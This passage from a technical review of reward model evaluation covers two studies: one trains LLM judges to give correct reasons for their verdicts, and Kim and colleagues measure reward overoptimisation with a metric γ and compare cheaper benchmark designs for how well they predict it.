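In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B as a judge in two ways, rewarding either correct verdicts alone or correct verdicts with matching reasons. Rewarding the reasons too barely changed accuracy on HelpSteer3, from 75.5% to 76.3%, but raised the fidelity score from 40.1% to 54.0%. The policies trained with these judges also improved, from an average of 59.4 to 61.7 on eight tests. The 8-billion-parameter version showed a similar gain, from 57.6 to 59.7. This experiment is better evidence for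 checking reasons than the correlation is, although the extra training signal may also have improved the judges in other ways.

The fidelity score depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's verdicts had the fewest mismatched reasons of any model tested, which may partly be because it also wrote the reference explanations. A judge can also have a valid reason that the reference explanation doesn't mention. A scalar reward model outputs no reasons, so the metric can't be applied to it.

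### Test designs that track overoptimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a cheap test that tracks overoptimisation itself. The work follows their RewardMATH benchmark and again concentrates on mathematics, where correctness can serve as the gold reward. They define the degree of overoptimisation as

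γ = ∫ | f(x) − h(x) | dx / ∫ f(x) dx

Here f is the gold curve for best-of-n, h is the curve of the reward model's own score, and x is the square root of the KL divergence. The integrals run from zero to the largest x tested. If the curves coincide, γ is 0.

γ can be positive even if the gold reward never falls. In the normal model with 75% accuracy, with both curves measured in standard deviations, the gold gain is always 0.71 times the gain in the reward model's score, so γ is (1 − 0.71)/0.71, or 0.41, even though the gold curve never stops rising. γ therefore mixes ordinary noise with the more dangerous errors at the top of the ranking.

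Kim and colleagues measured γ for 14 reward models using 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems. It strongly predicted the results of best-of-64 and PPO, with an r² (the squared Pearson correlation) above 0.7 for PPO. But measuring it takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, so they compared 16 smaller tests to see which tracked it best. The table gives r² with γ for a selection of them, with correctness as the gold reward:

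| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Scoring | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B policy | Llama-3-8B-Instruct policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by a person | 1 by a GPT-4 base model | Accuracy | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 by a GPT-4 base model | Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 by a randomly chosen model | Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 by randomly chosen models | Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.74 |
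| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 by randomly chosen models | Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3 styles of one GPT-4o solution | 3 styles of one GPT-4o solution | Average over pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 3 by randomly chosen models | 3 by randomly chosen models | Average over pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 3 by randomly chosen models | 3 by randomly chosen models | Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.84 |

"Accuracy" here requires every correct solution to score higher than every wrong one, while "average over pairs" gives credit for each of the nine comparisons separately.

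The first row is RewardBench's mathematics design, whose results barely predicted γ. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could rank many pairs by length and style. Rewriting the correct solutions and varying the source of the wrong ones raised r² from 0.03 to 0.82 for the first policy, without adding any responses. Longer lists raised it further, but by less. With 14 reward models, an r² of 0.82 has a 95% interval from about 0.52 to 0.94, so the advantage of lists over well-made pairs is uncertain.

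The sixth row follows the RM-Bench design. Restyling one solution three times adds little variety, and the resulting scores tracked γ much less well than scores based on three solutions from different models. RM-Bench can still show whether a reward model is biased towards style, which is separate from how far the model can be optimised.

Kim and colleagues also tested the design with three correct and three wrong responses on programming and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16. In programming, it predicted the results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. In safety, its r² was not significant, although its rank correlation was above 0.6.

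Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a benchmark only because it has the highest correlation with γ, and compare doing so to Goodhart's law. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another reached more than 0.83 with PPO. A difference of that size among 14 reward models could be chance, but there is also reason to expect it, because they calculate γ from best-of-n curves and a test selected to match γ may suit best-of-n more than PPO. Strict accuracy tracked best-of-n results closely but PPO results less closely, which they attribute to PPO needing a stable training signal more than a perfect ranking.
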